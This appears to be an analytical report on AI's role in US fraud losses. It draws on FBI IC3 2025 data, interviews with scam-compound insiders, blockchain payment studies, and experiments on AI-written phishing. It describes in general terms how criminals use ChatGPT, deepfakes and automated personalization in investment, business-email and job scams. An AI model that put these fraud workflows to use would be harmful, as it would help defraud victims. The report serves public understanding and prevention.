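The history of losses reported to IC3 also gives little reason to think that a new technology was the main cause. Losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Growth in each year since has been slower than in either of those years. AI may have helped criminals keep losses rising, for example by making it easier to talk to many victims at once.

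### Losses by age

People aged 60 or over lost $7.748 billion in 2025, or 37% of all reported losses, and filed more complaints than any other age group. The average loss rises steadily with age, as the table shows. The table's averages and last row are calculations from the FBI's figures.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss, rounded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
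| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |
| No age given | 218,829 | About $4.1 billion | $19,000 |

Older people usually have more savings to lose. Complainants over 60 accounted for 63% of losses from confidence/romance fraud and about half of losses from tech support fraud and government impersonation. Investment fraud cost them the most, at $3.5 billion, up from $1.8 billion in 2024.

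Their complaints rose 37% and their losses 59%. The FBI's press release, as reprinted in Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026), mistakenly gave the increase in losses as 37%. AARP correctly gave it as about 60%.

The average loss for this group rose 16%, from $33,200 in 2024 to $38,500 in 2025, if total losses are divided by all complaints in both years. The FBI's published averages are likely to confuse readers because they suggest a fall of more than half, from $83,000 to $38,500. The 2025 figure covers all complaints, but the 2024 figure must have a narrower base, probably only complaints with a loss.

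Some of the growth in the FBI's age-group figures occurred because more complaints included an age. The complaint form does not require one, and the FBI's age tables leave out people who don't give it. About 63% of complaints included an age in 2024, compared with 78% in 2025. This raised the count in every age group. Complaints from people under 60 who gave their age rose 49%, faster than those from older people.

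The effect is clearest in phishing, where total complaints barely changed but complaints from people over 60 more than doubled, from 23,252 to 48,064. That increase accounts for almost half the growth in this group's total complaints. IC3 learning the ages of more complainants is a more likely explanation than criminals suddenly moving from younger targets to older ones.

Missing ages affect the loss figures too. Complaints that included an age accounted for about 69% of losses in 2024 and 80% in 2025. If the share had stayed at 69% in 2025, and the missing losses were spread evenly across age groups, losses among people over 60 would have risen by a little under 40% instead of 59%, still more than the overall increase of 26%.

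The FTC also found rapid growth in losses among people aged 60 and over, from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, according to a summary of an FTC report by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks. Losses over $100,000 accounted for most of the increase. The FTC's 2024 total is only half of IC3's for the same age group.

People over 60 filed 3,143 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $352.5 million, or about $112,000 per complaint. They accounted for 14% of AI-related complaints but 39% of AI-related losses. Their share of losses from all internet crime was similar, at 37%, so the AI figures are little evidence that AI is especially dangerous to older people.

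People over 60 filed 20% of all complaints but a smaller share of those that mentioned AI. Criminals may use AI less against older people, or older victims may be less likely to recognize or mention it. The report gives separate AI figures for only one other age group, minors, so we can't tell whether mentions of AI decline steadily with age.

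## How does AI figure in investment and cryptocurrency fraud?

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses in the FBI's report. However, only 6% of investment fraud complaints and 7% of investment fraud losses are labeled as AI-related.

Most investment fraud now involves cryptocurrency. Of the 72,984 investment complaints in 2025, 61,559 had the Cryptocurrency descriptor, 48% more than in 2024. The FBI lists losses from these complaints as $7.228 billion in one table and $7.278 billion in another, about 84% of all investment losses in either case. People over 60 lost $2.76 billion of this, or about $202,000 per complaint.

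The FBI treats all 61,559 complaints as cryptocurrency investment fraud, a long scam in which criminals gain someone's trust and then direct them to a fake trading platform. The total probably also includes some quicker scams, because any investment complaint that mentions cryptocurrency counts toward it.

The most detailed evidence on how these criminals use AI comes from people who worked for them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior or specialized roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT daily. The crime is widely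 known as "pig butchering", a term the researchers avoid because it demeans the victims.

### From the first message to the recovery scam

The fraud begins with a text message, an advertisement, or an approach on social media or a dating app. Many of the texts look as if they went to the wrong number. Workers send messages in bulk from accounts they set up with other people's identities, which cost $70 to $100 each. An AI model can vary the greeting slightly for each recipient, which may help the messages get past spam filters. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described this kind of automation. A one-line text needs little variety, and bulk messaging without AI works as long as a few people reply.

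Scammers then screen the people who reply. A Malaysian trafficking victim told the researchers that workers had to learn each target's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. The scammer also suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy. This puts the conversation out of reach of the social media company's safety systems. AI adds almost nothing to this step, since any plausible excuse for switching apps will do.

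AI helps most with building trust, which takes weeks or months. Workers ask ChatGPT to rewrite their rough drafts in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also paste in the target's messages and ask for a suitable reply. Its translations let them write to people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

Some targets ask for a video call, and face-swapping software lets a worker appear briefly as the person in the profile photos. At least 75% of the 34 insiders reported the use of AI-generated faces or voices. The software is cheap for a criminal business. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), by TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for investigators, describes a vendor that charges about $500 for a face model for one operator and $3,000 for a year of deepfake service.

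Scammers can also win trust without these tools. Some operations have a real person appear on video calls. Workers receive scripts and weeks of training, and the characters they play are simple. One survivor in Myanmar posed as a successful woman in her 30s in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask for details about it. Kim Sawyer, a former university professor in Melbourne, told UN News (2026) that the scammer in an investment fraud had a British accent and "used all the right financial market terms". The Sawyers were experienced stock market investors.

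The scammer then introduces the fake trading platform. AI could help write its code and text, but criminals can already buy a finished one. A team leader told a Chinese trafficking victim that a replica trading site cost a little over $200 on the shopping site Taobao, including source code and versions for laptops, tablets and phones. The operators can display any profit they choose. They often let the victim withdraw a small amount of real money early on, which is more persuasive than anything on the site.

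Once the victim trusts the platform, the criminals press for larger deposits. They may offer a loan or claim that an opportunity is about to end. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists take over at this stage. The bosses won't leave it to ordinary workers because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation, and the researchers expect them to be equally reluctant to leave it to software. AI therefore seems to have its smallest role when victims hand over the most money.

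When victims try to withdraw their money, the operators demand that they first pay taxes and fees. Suppose a woman deposits $1,000, withdraws $200, and then deposits $60,000. The site shows a balance of $210,000, and the operators demand a 15% tax before they will release the money. She pays $31,500, and they stop responding. She has lost $92,300, about a third of it to a tax on profits that never existed. The operators can do this without AI, although AI could make the invented bill and the customer service messages look more professional.

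The last stage is often an offer to recover the lost money for a fee. The FBI received more complaints in 2025 about recovery scammers who posed as government officials or recovery firms, and it has warned about fictitious law firms. AI can write convincing legal letters or produce a video of an official, as in the scheme that sent people to a fake IC3 website. But victims who have just lost their savings may believe a much cruder offer. If the same criminals are behind both scams, they already know how much the victim lost.

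### Investment clubs and fake endorsements

Another form of investment fraud uses real stocks instead of a fake platform. The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs Accessed on Social Media* (2025) describes a "ramp-and-dump" scheme, in which criminals secretly acquire much of a company's low-priced stock. They then advertise an investment club on social media and direct people to a group on a messaging app. Some group members may be bots or fake accounts, and the organizers may pose as a real brokerage or a well-known stock analyst.

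For weeks or months, the organizers encourage members to buy the stock, which raises its price. Then the organizers sell their own shares and the price collapses. Because the victims bought a real stock, often through a legitimate broker, they can see real gains in their accounts until the collapse. Some may conclude that they made a bad investment and never report a crime.

The FBI said in July 2025 that complaints about ramp-and-dump fraud had risen by at least 300% from 2024. For the full year, it counted about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs, with $160 million in losses, or about $100,000 per complaint. *Social Media ‘Investment Group’ Imposter Scams Continue to Rise*, an alert from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, dates a sharp rise in complaints to fall 2023.

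The July notice mentions bots but not deepfakes. The FBI added deepfakes in April 2026, when it described fake endorsements on social media and in video calls. *Social Media Pump-and-Dump Investment Scam*, by the security company Group-IB, describes the same method, with deepfake advertisements that bring victims in the United States and Australia into WhatsApp groups.

A deepfake endorsement mainly helps criminals recruit victims. A famous person appears to vouch for the club, so the criminals do not need to build a relationship with each victim before making an offer. One video can also reach far more people than a worker can text. After a victim joins the club, the scheme can continue with ordinary messages and a rising stock price.

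The FBI does not count deepfake endorsements separately. Even if all losses from investment clubs were AI-related, they would make up only a quarter of the $632 million AI total. But criminals can use the same kind of video to advertise a fake cryptocurrency platform, so losses from deepfake endorsements could exceed the clubs' losses.

In March 2025, ABC 7 reported that seven people faced charges in a US ramp-and-dump case and that authorities had seized $214 million, according to *'Ramp-and-Dump' Scams Are Surging*, a customer guide from the bank Synovus. A trade article, *Pump-and-Dump Scheme Targets Retail Investors*, describes what appears to be the same case. The stock, which traded as CLEU, fell nearly 99% after the company disclosed how many shares really existed. The US government was trying to return the seized money to investors.

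The seizure alone was larger than the $160 million in investment club losses that people reported to IC3 for all of 2025. The victims were in several countries, and many may never have contacted IC3, so the FBI's figure probably misses much of this crime.

The warning signs in the case were unsolicited tips, promises of high returns with little risk, and people impersonating real advisers. Criminals can do all of this without AI, and they can even create false official records. An investor alert from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) links to the indictment of a Hong Kong businessman over false adviser forms, which were filed with the agency for sham firms in a ramp-and-dump scheme. An investor who looked up such a firm could have found a filing that seemed genuine.

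### AI as the bait

Some criminals advertise trading bots or investment platforms as AI-powered, though these products may not exist. The pitch gives investors a modern-sounding explanation for profits that would otherwise seem impossible. It also discourages questions, since few customers expect to understand how a trading algorithm works.

TRM Labs reported in August 2026 that 17% of cryptocurrency scams with active websites claimed to sell AI products. They were the third-largest group, after fake cryptocurrency exchanges and scams that promise quick profits from trading foreign currencies.

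Scams that advertise fake AI products could explain a large part of the FBI's AI-related investment complaints. If 17% of the 61,559 cryptocurrency investment complaints in 2025 involved a supposed AI product, that would be about 10,500 complaints, more than twice the 4,356 investment complaints that IC3 labeled as AI-related. This comparison is rough, because some websites attract many more victims than others and TRM Labs' 17% figure is from 2026. But it suggests that fake AI products could account for all of the AI-related investment complaints, even if no scammer used deepfakes or AI-written messages.

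Victims are also more likely to mention AI when it was part of the offer than when a scam worker used ChatGPT without the victim knowing. The FBI's count therefore probably gives too much weight to scams that use AI as a selling point, and too little to scams where AI helped carry out the fraud.

TRM Labs found that some victims mention AI in scam reports because they used tools such as ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam. In the reports it studies, the frequency of AI mentions rose about 25-fold from 2022 to 2026, but the frequency of reports in which AI was part of the scam rose only about 13-fold. Victims' use of AI to check for scams accounted for the rest of the increase. IC3's count may also include such complaints.

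The difference matters for prevention because software that detects cloned voices or altered video cannot protect someone from a website that only pretends to use AI. A bank's warning about guaranteed returns might help, because the promise is false whatever technology the seller claims to have.

### The people behind the messages

The FBI says organized criminals in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment fraud and use trafficking victims as forced labor. According to the UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026), criminals have trafficked hundreds of thousands of people from dozens of countries into scam operations, mostly in this region. Survivors described torture, sexual abuse, food deprivation and solitary confinement. Some said border officials had helped the recruiters.

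Other workers take part willingly. In April 2025 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) described the workforce as including both trafficking victims and "complicit individuals", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The compounds range from purpose-built complexes to converted casinos and apartment blocks. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

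The losses are also hard to measure. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports UNODC's estimate that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. UN News put US losses to operations based in Southeast Asia at $10 billion in 2024. That is more than the $6.57 billion IC3 recorded for all investment fraud that year, so the estimate must include other crimes or losses not reported to IC3.

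US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, with overseeing compounds in Cambodia where trafficked workers were forced to run investment and romance scams. The United States also moved to seize more than $15 billion in alleged proceeds. In a report republished by Asia Times, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis summarizes the charges without mentioning AI. The case shows that forced labor can support fraud on this scale, though the workers may also have used AI.

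A July 2026 report from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime documented generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud in the industry, according to Koroleva. The office's April 2025 report said specialized suppliers were selling deepfakes and other AI services to the criminal groups. Neither finding establishes how much of the work AI does.

In interviews by Gressel and colleagues, 30 of the 34 insiders who discussed AI said that workers reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a user's location. Managers had forbidden Chinese AI models because they feared government surveillance. They also gave workers collections of prompts that had produced good results. A few operations were testing software that let one worker chat with several victims at once.

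The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, where 87% found targets and built trust, and the other 13% handled management, the final stage of the fraud, money laundering and technology. The researchers conclude that AI could replace most of the 87% because their work consists of scripted text conversations. Their experiment with an AI agent supports this. But none of the insiders reported an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage, and they said this was because trafficked labor was still cheaper than AI.

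TRM Labs goes further and says that AI chat has already replaced scripted human operators in conversations with victims. It gives no figures for this, and later in the same report it says that the compounds still depend on a large trafficked workforce. Both descriptions could be partly right if workers now supervise AI-written conversations. The interviews are better evidence of how the compounds operated in 2024 and 2025, because they were with people who had worked there.

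Recruitment also suggests that human language skills remain valuable. Koroleva reported that UNODC found job advertisements for speakers of languages such as German, Polish, Swedish and English. Recruiters would have less reason to look for these people if AI translation were good enough for every part of the fraud. They may want fluent speakers for phone calls, or for conversations in which a delay or an odd phrase would raise suspicion.

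Chainalysis found a further sign of human labor in payment records. Its head of cyber threat intelligence, Jacqueline Burns Koven, told a US Senate committee that payments to these scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022 (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). She presented the pattern as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important part. It also suggests that the scams could not run normally without them, since software could keep running through the holiday. However, payments could still drop in a largely automated operation if only the senior staff who collect the money were away.

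The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the 34 insiders are not a random sample of the industry. The 87% figure comes mainly from one division. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected automation to spread as AI became cheaper and police raids made large compounds riskier to run, so labor may no longer have the same cost advantage.

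Even so, if daily ChatGPT use is typical of the compounds, criminals use AI in far more investment fraud than the 6% of complaints that mention it. AI did not necessarily cause most of the losses, because this use includes workers who only correct a few sentences with ChatGPT, and their victims might have paid without the corrections.

### Estimates from payment records

Researchers can also look for evidence of AI use in criminals' spending. A blockchain is a shared, usually public record of cryptocurrency transactions that shows payments between coded addresses without naming their owners. Companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs work out which addresses belong to scams and which belong to the scammers' suppliers. Both companies sell tracing software to governments and businesses, so they benefit when customers see cryptocurrency crime as a serious and growing threat.

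Chainalysis compared scams with and without visible payments to Chinese-language AI vendors. The vendors, many of them on the messaging app Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Burns Koven gave these results to the Senate committee in January 2026; the ratios are calculated from her figures.

| Measure | Visible payments to AI vendors | No visible payments | Ratio |
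|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven interpreted the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, and the higher revenue as a sign that it makes them more persuasive. Both effects are plausible, and the interviews support the first. But large, successful operations can also afford more tools, and they would earn more than small ones even if the tools did nothing.

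Her testimony gives good reason to suspect that size explains much of the gap. By Chainalysis's measure, scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective. A batch of social media accounts is unlikely to multiply a scam's income by 238. These purchases are probably a sign of professional criminals, and payments to AI vendors may be too.

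The comparison group is also uncertain, because some scams in the "no visible payments" column almost certainly use AI. Burns Koven acknowledged that many scam operations buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, which Chainalysis cannot see on a blockchain. A worker with an ordinary ChatGPT account would leave no blockchain payment either. A better test would follow the same scams before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, and compare them with similar scams whose operators bought nothing.

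Estimates of total cryptocurrency scam revenue vary widely too. Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion in payments to scams in 2025 and expected the figure to exceed $17 billion as it found more criminal addresses. Its estimate for 2024 had grown from $9.9 billion to $12 billion in this way, according to the report in Asia Times. In August 2026, TRM Labs put the 2025 total at $35 billion. *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud*, which TRM Labs published earlier that year, had estimated about $30 billion. With totals this far apart, any estimate of AI's share in dollars would be very uncertain.

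Chainalysis also found that the average payment to a scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, while the average loss in IC3's cryptocurrency investment complaints fell by roughly 15%. The two figures measure different things, because one victim can make many payments, and Chainalysis includes other kinds of scams and victims worldwide. Neither figure alone can show whether AI helps criminals take more from each person.

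Outside researchers have tested little of this data. According to Thomson Reuters, Chainalysis is one of the few companies in the field whose data academics have examined in a peer-reviewed study, and that study covered a tiny sample. A US court has accepted blockchain evidence in a money laundering case. Such tests concern whether a company can trace money correctly, not whether AI made a scam more profitable.

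TRM Labs said in *AI-enabled Fraud* that reports of scams involving generative AI rose by 456% in the year to April 2025. The reports came from Chainabuse, the company's public fraud-reporting website, so they have the same weakness as IC3's complaints. TRM Labs later put growth over the past year at roughly 500%, without explaining how it had calculated the figure.

TRM Labs' 2026 index gives AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime a score of 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. The score combines how common AI is in each type of crime, how many stages of the crime involve it, and how advanced its use is. Where TRM Labs cannot measure something directly, its experts estimate it. The index may be a reasonable summary of their opinion, but the score is not the percentage of cases in which criminals use AI.

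TRM Labs reported that losses from AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but cautioned that the increase started from a very small base and depends on a single unusually large report.

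## How is AI used to deceive businesses?

IC3 received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (BEC) in 2025. Losses totaled $3.047 billion, second only to investment fraud. Only 135 of the BEC complaints, about 0.5%, had the AI Related descriptor, and they accounted for $30.3 million, or 1% of BEC losses.

AI came up in a smaller share of BEC complaints than of all complaints (2.2%), and only phishing/spoofing and ransomware had lower shares than BEC, at about 0.4% each (calculated from the FBI's tables). Phishing and BEC both rely on written messages, which criminals can easily produce with AI and victims can rarely recognize as AI-generated. The low shares probably depend more on how often victims notice AI than on how often criminals use it.

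The average loss in AI-related business email compromise (BEC) complaints was about $224,000, compared with $122,000 in other BEC complaints. Only 135 of the BEC complaints were AI-related, so one or two very large thefts could account for the difference.

### How the fraud works

A BEC criminal first works out who pays whom. Company websites and staff lists often name the people who handle invoices, and public records can show that a city has hired a builder. AI can speed up this research. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for information about volunteers. It produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases, usually after reading two to five sources. The volunteers had given their affiliation and field of work, which made them easier to find.

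The criminal then breaks into a mailbox or imitates one. To break in, the criminal can use AI to write a phishing email that leads an employee to a fake login page, which collects the password. Imitating a mailbox may only require an address that differs from the real one by a letter. A stolen mailbox is more useful, because the criminal can read old invoices, see when a large payment is due, and reply within a genuine conversation.

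When a payment is due, a criminal sends the victim a message with new bank details. AI can write the message in the style of an executive or supplier, which helps most when the criminal has no real messages to copy or doesn't write the victim's language well. A criminal with access to a supplier's email account can resend a genuine invoice with a different account number, which takes almost no writing.

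An employee who receives a fraudulent email requesting a transfer may phone to check it. The criminal could answer in a cloned voice, or call the employee first and request the transfer in that voice. If the employee has never spoken to the real person and dials the number in the email, an accomplice can answer without using a cloned voice.

After the payment, the criminal has to move the money before a bank can stop it. The FBI describes a case from March 2025 in which an older home buyer in Missouri received wire instructions that seemed to come from the title company, which handles the closing of a US property sale. The buyer sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner, who was the victim of an overpayment scam, had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Banks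 froze money from the first payment and issued a recall for the second.

The FBI does not mention AI in either case, and both frauds could have been carried out without it. The home buyer was expecting wire instructions, and the receiving bank account belonged to a real person.

### How often AI writes the emails

The best measurement of AI use in BEC comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the email security company Barracuda. They examined hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

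Nobody can tell for certain whether AI wrote an email just by reading it. The researchers assumed that people wrote almost all emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they could estimate a detector's error rate from the share of those emails it labeled as AI-generated. For example, if a detector flagged 2% of the older emails and 30% of the newer ones, mistakes would explain only about 2 of the 30 percentage points, unless people's own writing had also changed.

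By April 2025, AI was generating 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC) emails, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The researchers tried three detection methods and used the most precise one. They consider the estimates conservative because a detector that rarely mislabels human writing will miss some AI-written text.

The 14% figure is about 25 times the share of BEC complaints that mention AI. If AI had written the emails behind 14% of the BEC complaints in 2025, that would be about 3,500 complaints, compared with the 135 that mention AI. This is only an illustration, because Barracuda's systems caught the emails it counted, while the emails behind most large losses must have reached someone who believed them. AI could have written a larger or smaller share of the emails that got past Barracuda. The 14% figure also covers only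 one month early in the year, when the share was still rising.

Recipients would struggle to notice this use of AI. Barracuda reports that the AI-generated emails were more formal than the human-written ones, with more sophisticated language and fewer grammatical errors. In business correspondence, these features make a sender look competent. Many honest companies also use AI to write emails, so a recipient who recognized AI writing still would not know whether the email was fraudulent.

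A detector also cannot show that AI caused a loss, since it may flag an email in which a chatbot only corrected the grammar. Much of the AI use seems to have been of this kind. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said attackers mainly used AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The AI-generated emails were no more urgent in tone than the others. The attackers also seem to have used AI to produce several versions of a message and see which worked best.

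The FBI's totals for business email compromise (BEC) show no sudden jump as AI-written emails became common. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints rose 15% and losses rose only 3%. If AI-written emails were much better at getting companies to pay, losses should have risen faster, unless companies improved their defenses at the same time. The totals are too broad to rule out a modest effect.

### Do AI-written emails work better?

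Experiments can compare AI-written and human-written emails more directly, because the researchers know which emails were written by AI. Most of these experiments measure how many people click a link in a simulated phishing email.

In early experiments, AI wrote effective phishing emails but did not consistently outperform people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails on 112 volunteers. Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 19–28%, compared with 30–44% for emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a method based on psychological manipulation. Combining GPT-4 with that method gave 43–81%, a range too wide to show whether the AI had helped.

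*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested a situation closer to BEC, in which phishing emails seemed to come from inside the recipients' organization. Of 684 people who received AI-written emails, 87 (12.7%) clicked the link and 35 (5.1%) then entered data. The results for human-written emails were similar.

Heiding and colleagues published a newer experiment in February 2026, though they used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and email lists at universities. AI-written emails based on online research about each person had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails written by human experts. The click rate was 56% for emails that a person had helped the AI write and 12% for generic phishing emails.

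These results suggest that AI had caught up with the experts, but the groups were small. If they were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so one person's click would change its group's result by four percentage points. The volunteers also expected to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they may have been less suspicious of messages from strangers than an accountant at work would be.

AI did less well in a much larger field test. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular security training. For 3,310 of them, software searched the web for the person's email address, summarized the results in a profile, chose a plausible sender, and wrote an email. A senior researcher did the same by hand for another 100, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone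 else received a generic email, either an AI-written survey invitation or a human-written password request.

| Study | People | Generic emails | Personalized by AI | Written by human experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The human expert's emails were more than twice as successful as the AI's, even though both had the same kind of public information. One likely reason is that the researchers used small, freely available models that could run on a single graphics processor. In a brief trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. Neither experiment shows what the best models of late 2026 can do, and the gap between AI and the human expert may since have narrowed or disappeared.

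Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because only employees with public information online could receive personalized emails, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among employees with public information, the generic emails had click rates of about 7% when AI wrote them and about 5% when a person did, averaged across the study's three subgroups. Compared with these rates, personalization multiplied the click rate by between 1.5 and 2. This estimate is rough because only about 300 people with public information received each generic email.

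The AI's emails were less effective when it had more information about the target. Employees with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest. The researchers found that the AI reused fewer specific details when it had more material, so its emails became vaguer. People with long public profiles may also be more cautious because they receive more unsolicited email.

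AI's clearest advantage was that it saved time and money. The human expert needed almost 12 hours to write 100 emails, or about seven minutes each. The software took about 45 seconds per email, and each one cost roughly three cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

The time AI saves in writing emails matters less for BEC than for mass phishing. A criminal who stands to gain $123,000, the average loss in a BEC complaint, can justify spending several hours on one email, while a spammer who expects a few cents from each message can't. This difference may explain why Barracuda's researchers found AI-generated text in half of spam but only a seventh of BEC emails.

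Click rates also measure only the start of a fraud. A click may give a criminal the password to a mailbox, but the criminal still has to find an invoice and persuade someone to pay it. Many BEC emails contain no link. None of these experiments tested whether AI makes an employee more likely to send money, which would be difficult to study without risking a real payment.

Some software may be better than people at catching these emails. The German university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 test emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of phishing emails in a test on 381 messages and flagged none of the legitimate ones. The AI models that Heiding and colleagues tested did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. Such a system looks for signs of fraud, so it doesn't have to determine whether AI wrote the text.

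### From emails to calls

Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who helped lead the study with Barracuda, said AI-written email was no reason to panic yet, as long as the messages "remain text-based", according to Wang. But many criminals use email only to start a phone call.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. Most asked the recipient to follow a link, but emails about invoices more often asked for a phone call. In an older collection used for comparison, the share of invoice emails requesting offline contact, such as a call, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. The share that relied on links fell from 54.1% in 2024 to 33.6% in 2025.

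About 5% of the emails had a PDF attached, most often a fake invoice that asked the recipient to call or otherwise make contact offline. These emails had less text than the rest, so a filter that checks only text and links would have less to inspect. Other emails included a calendar invitation, which could show a phone number again in a reminder.

Park and colleagues did not test whether AI had written the emails, and these bulk messages are generally less targeted than business email compromise (BEC). The shift toward calls gives criminals more opportunities to use AI-generated speech, but they don't need a cloned voice to impersonate a billing department, because the victim has never heard the real employee speak. Cloning matters more when the victim knows the person being impersonated.

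The best-known case of this kind took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. A finance employee received a message, seemingly from the company's UK-based chief financial officer, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing.

The criminals then invited the employee to a video conference in which every other participant was a deepfake. The fakes looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. Hong Kong police said the criminals had made them from publicly available recordings. The figures on the screen mostly gave instructions and barely interacted with the employee, which suggests the criminals had prepared the video in advance.

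The call reassured the employee, who made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with the company's head office. Police announced the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

This fraud mostly followed the usual pattern of business email compromise (BEC). A supposed executive demanded secrecy, and an employee sent money to unfamiliar accounts without checking through another channel. But AI seems to have mattered more here than when it only corrects an email's grammar, because the employee doubted the written message until seeing familiar faces. A call to the chief financial officer on a known number would probably have stopped the fraud, however good the deepfakes were.

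The Arup theft equaled about 85% of all the AI-related BEC losses that IC3 recorded in 2025, so at most one of the 135 complaints can have involved a loss of that size. The case shows what a deepfake call can do, but it does not show how often criminals use such calls.

The 135 complaints probably include a disproportionate number of frauds that involved fake voices or video, because someone who learns that a colleague on a video call was fake can hardly describe the crime without mentioning it.

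### False job applicants

The FBI also describes criminals who use altered or cloned voices in online job interviews. An interviewer may notice that the applicant's lips do not match the words, or hear a cough while the person on the screen sits still. The FBI gave almost the same description in a June 2022 notice about remote jobs, when deepfake tools were much cruder, so today's fake applicants may be harder to spot.

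The FBI's IC3 received 691 AI-related complaints of employment fraud, with losses of $12.6 million. They made up 2.8% of all employment fraud complaints and 3.5% of the losses, much higher shares than for BEC.

The figure does not fit the example, because IC3 defines employment fraud as a crime against the worker, who believes a job is real and loses money through it. Suppose a woman gets a remote job after an interview with an AI-generated recruiter, then pays $2,000 for office equipment that never arrives. Her complaint fits IC3's definition. A company that unknowingly hires a criminal who uses a cloned voice is also a victim of fraud, but it is the employer, and its main loss may be confidential data.

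The FBI says that with false job applicants "there does not seem to be significant dollar loss associated", since they generally want access to private computer networks, but its next sentence reports losses of almost $13 million. Much of that money probably came from job seekers. People in their twenties filed 4,555 employment fraud complaints of all kinds, compared with 1,250 about business email compromise, as one would expect if most employment fraud victims were looking for work.

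Some AI-related employment complaints may not involve AI. A fake employer could offer payment for "training AI" and then demand a deposit before releasing the wages. The victim would mention AI in the complaint because it was part of the offer, as with fake trading bots.

The FBI says North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get remote IT jobs under false pretenses and earn money for its weapons program. Some have also used their access to steal company data or help other cybercriminals. The FBI issued notices about these workers in January and July 2025, and the January notice covered those who extort their employers with stolen data. IC3 complaints helped the FBI identify dozens of victim companies.

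KnowBe4, a US company that trains employees to recognize phishing, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer. The applicant used a real American's stolen identity, passed a background check, and appeared in four video interviews. The application photo was a stock image altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the new employee's work computer began loading malware, and said it had lost no data.

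AI played only a small part in that case. A real person answered the interviewers' questions, and the stolen identity got the applicant through the background check. Better voice and video tools could let one skilled worker attend interviews under many names or hide an accent that does not match the application.

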